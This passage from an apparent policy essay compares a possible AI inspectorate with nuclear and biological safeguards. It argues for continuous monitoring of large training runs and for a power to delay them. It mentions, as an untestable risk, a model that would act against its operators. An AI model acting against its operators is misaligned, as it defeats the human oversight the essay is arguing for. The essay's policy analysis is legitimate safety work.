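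Speed is another difference. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of weapons-usable material within about a month, because turning it into a bomb takes roughly that long. A run of 10^26 operations could be over in days at the largest AI site, so quarterly inspections would come too late. Monitoring would have to be continuous, or the run would need approval before it started.

Nuclear and biological inspectors also know what they are looking for. Dugway's staff had a test for whether spores were alive, though they performed it badly. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model would act against its operators if it could. An AI inspectorate could confirm that engineers had followed a procedure, but it couldn't yet certify the result as safe. That is an argument for giving it the power to delay.

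The nuclear and biological rules also improved after accidents. Congress created the safety board after Hanford had been leaking for decades, and regulators tightened the anthrax rules after the shipments. If a critical attempt with AI went wrong, legislators would have no chance to fix the rules afterward.
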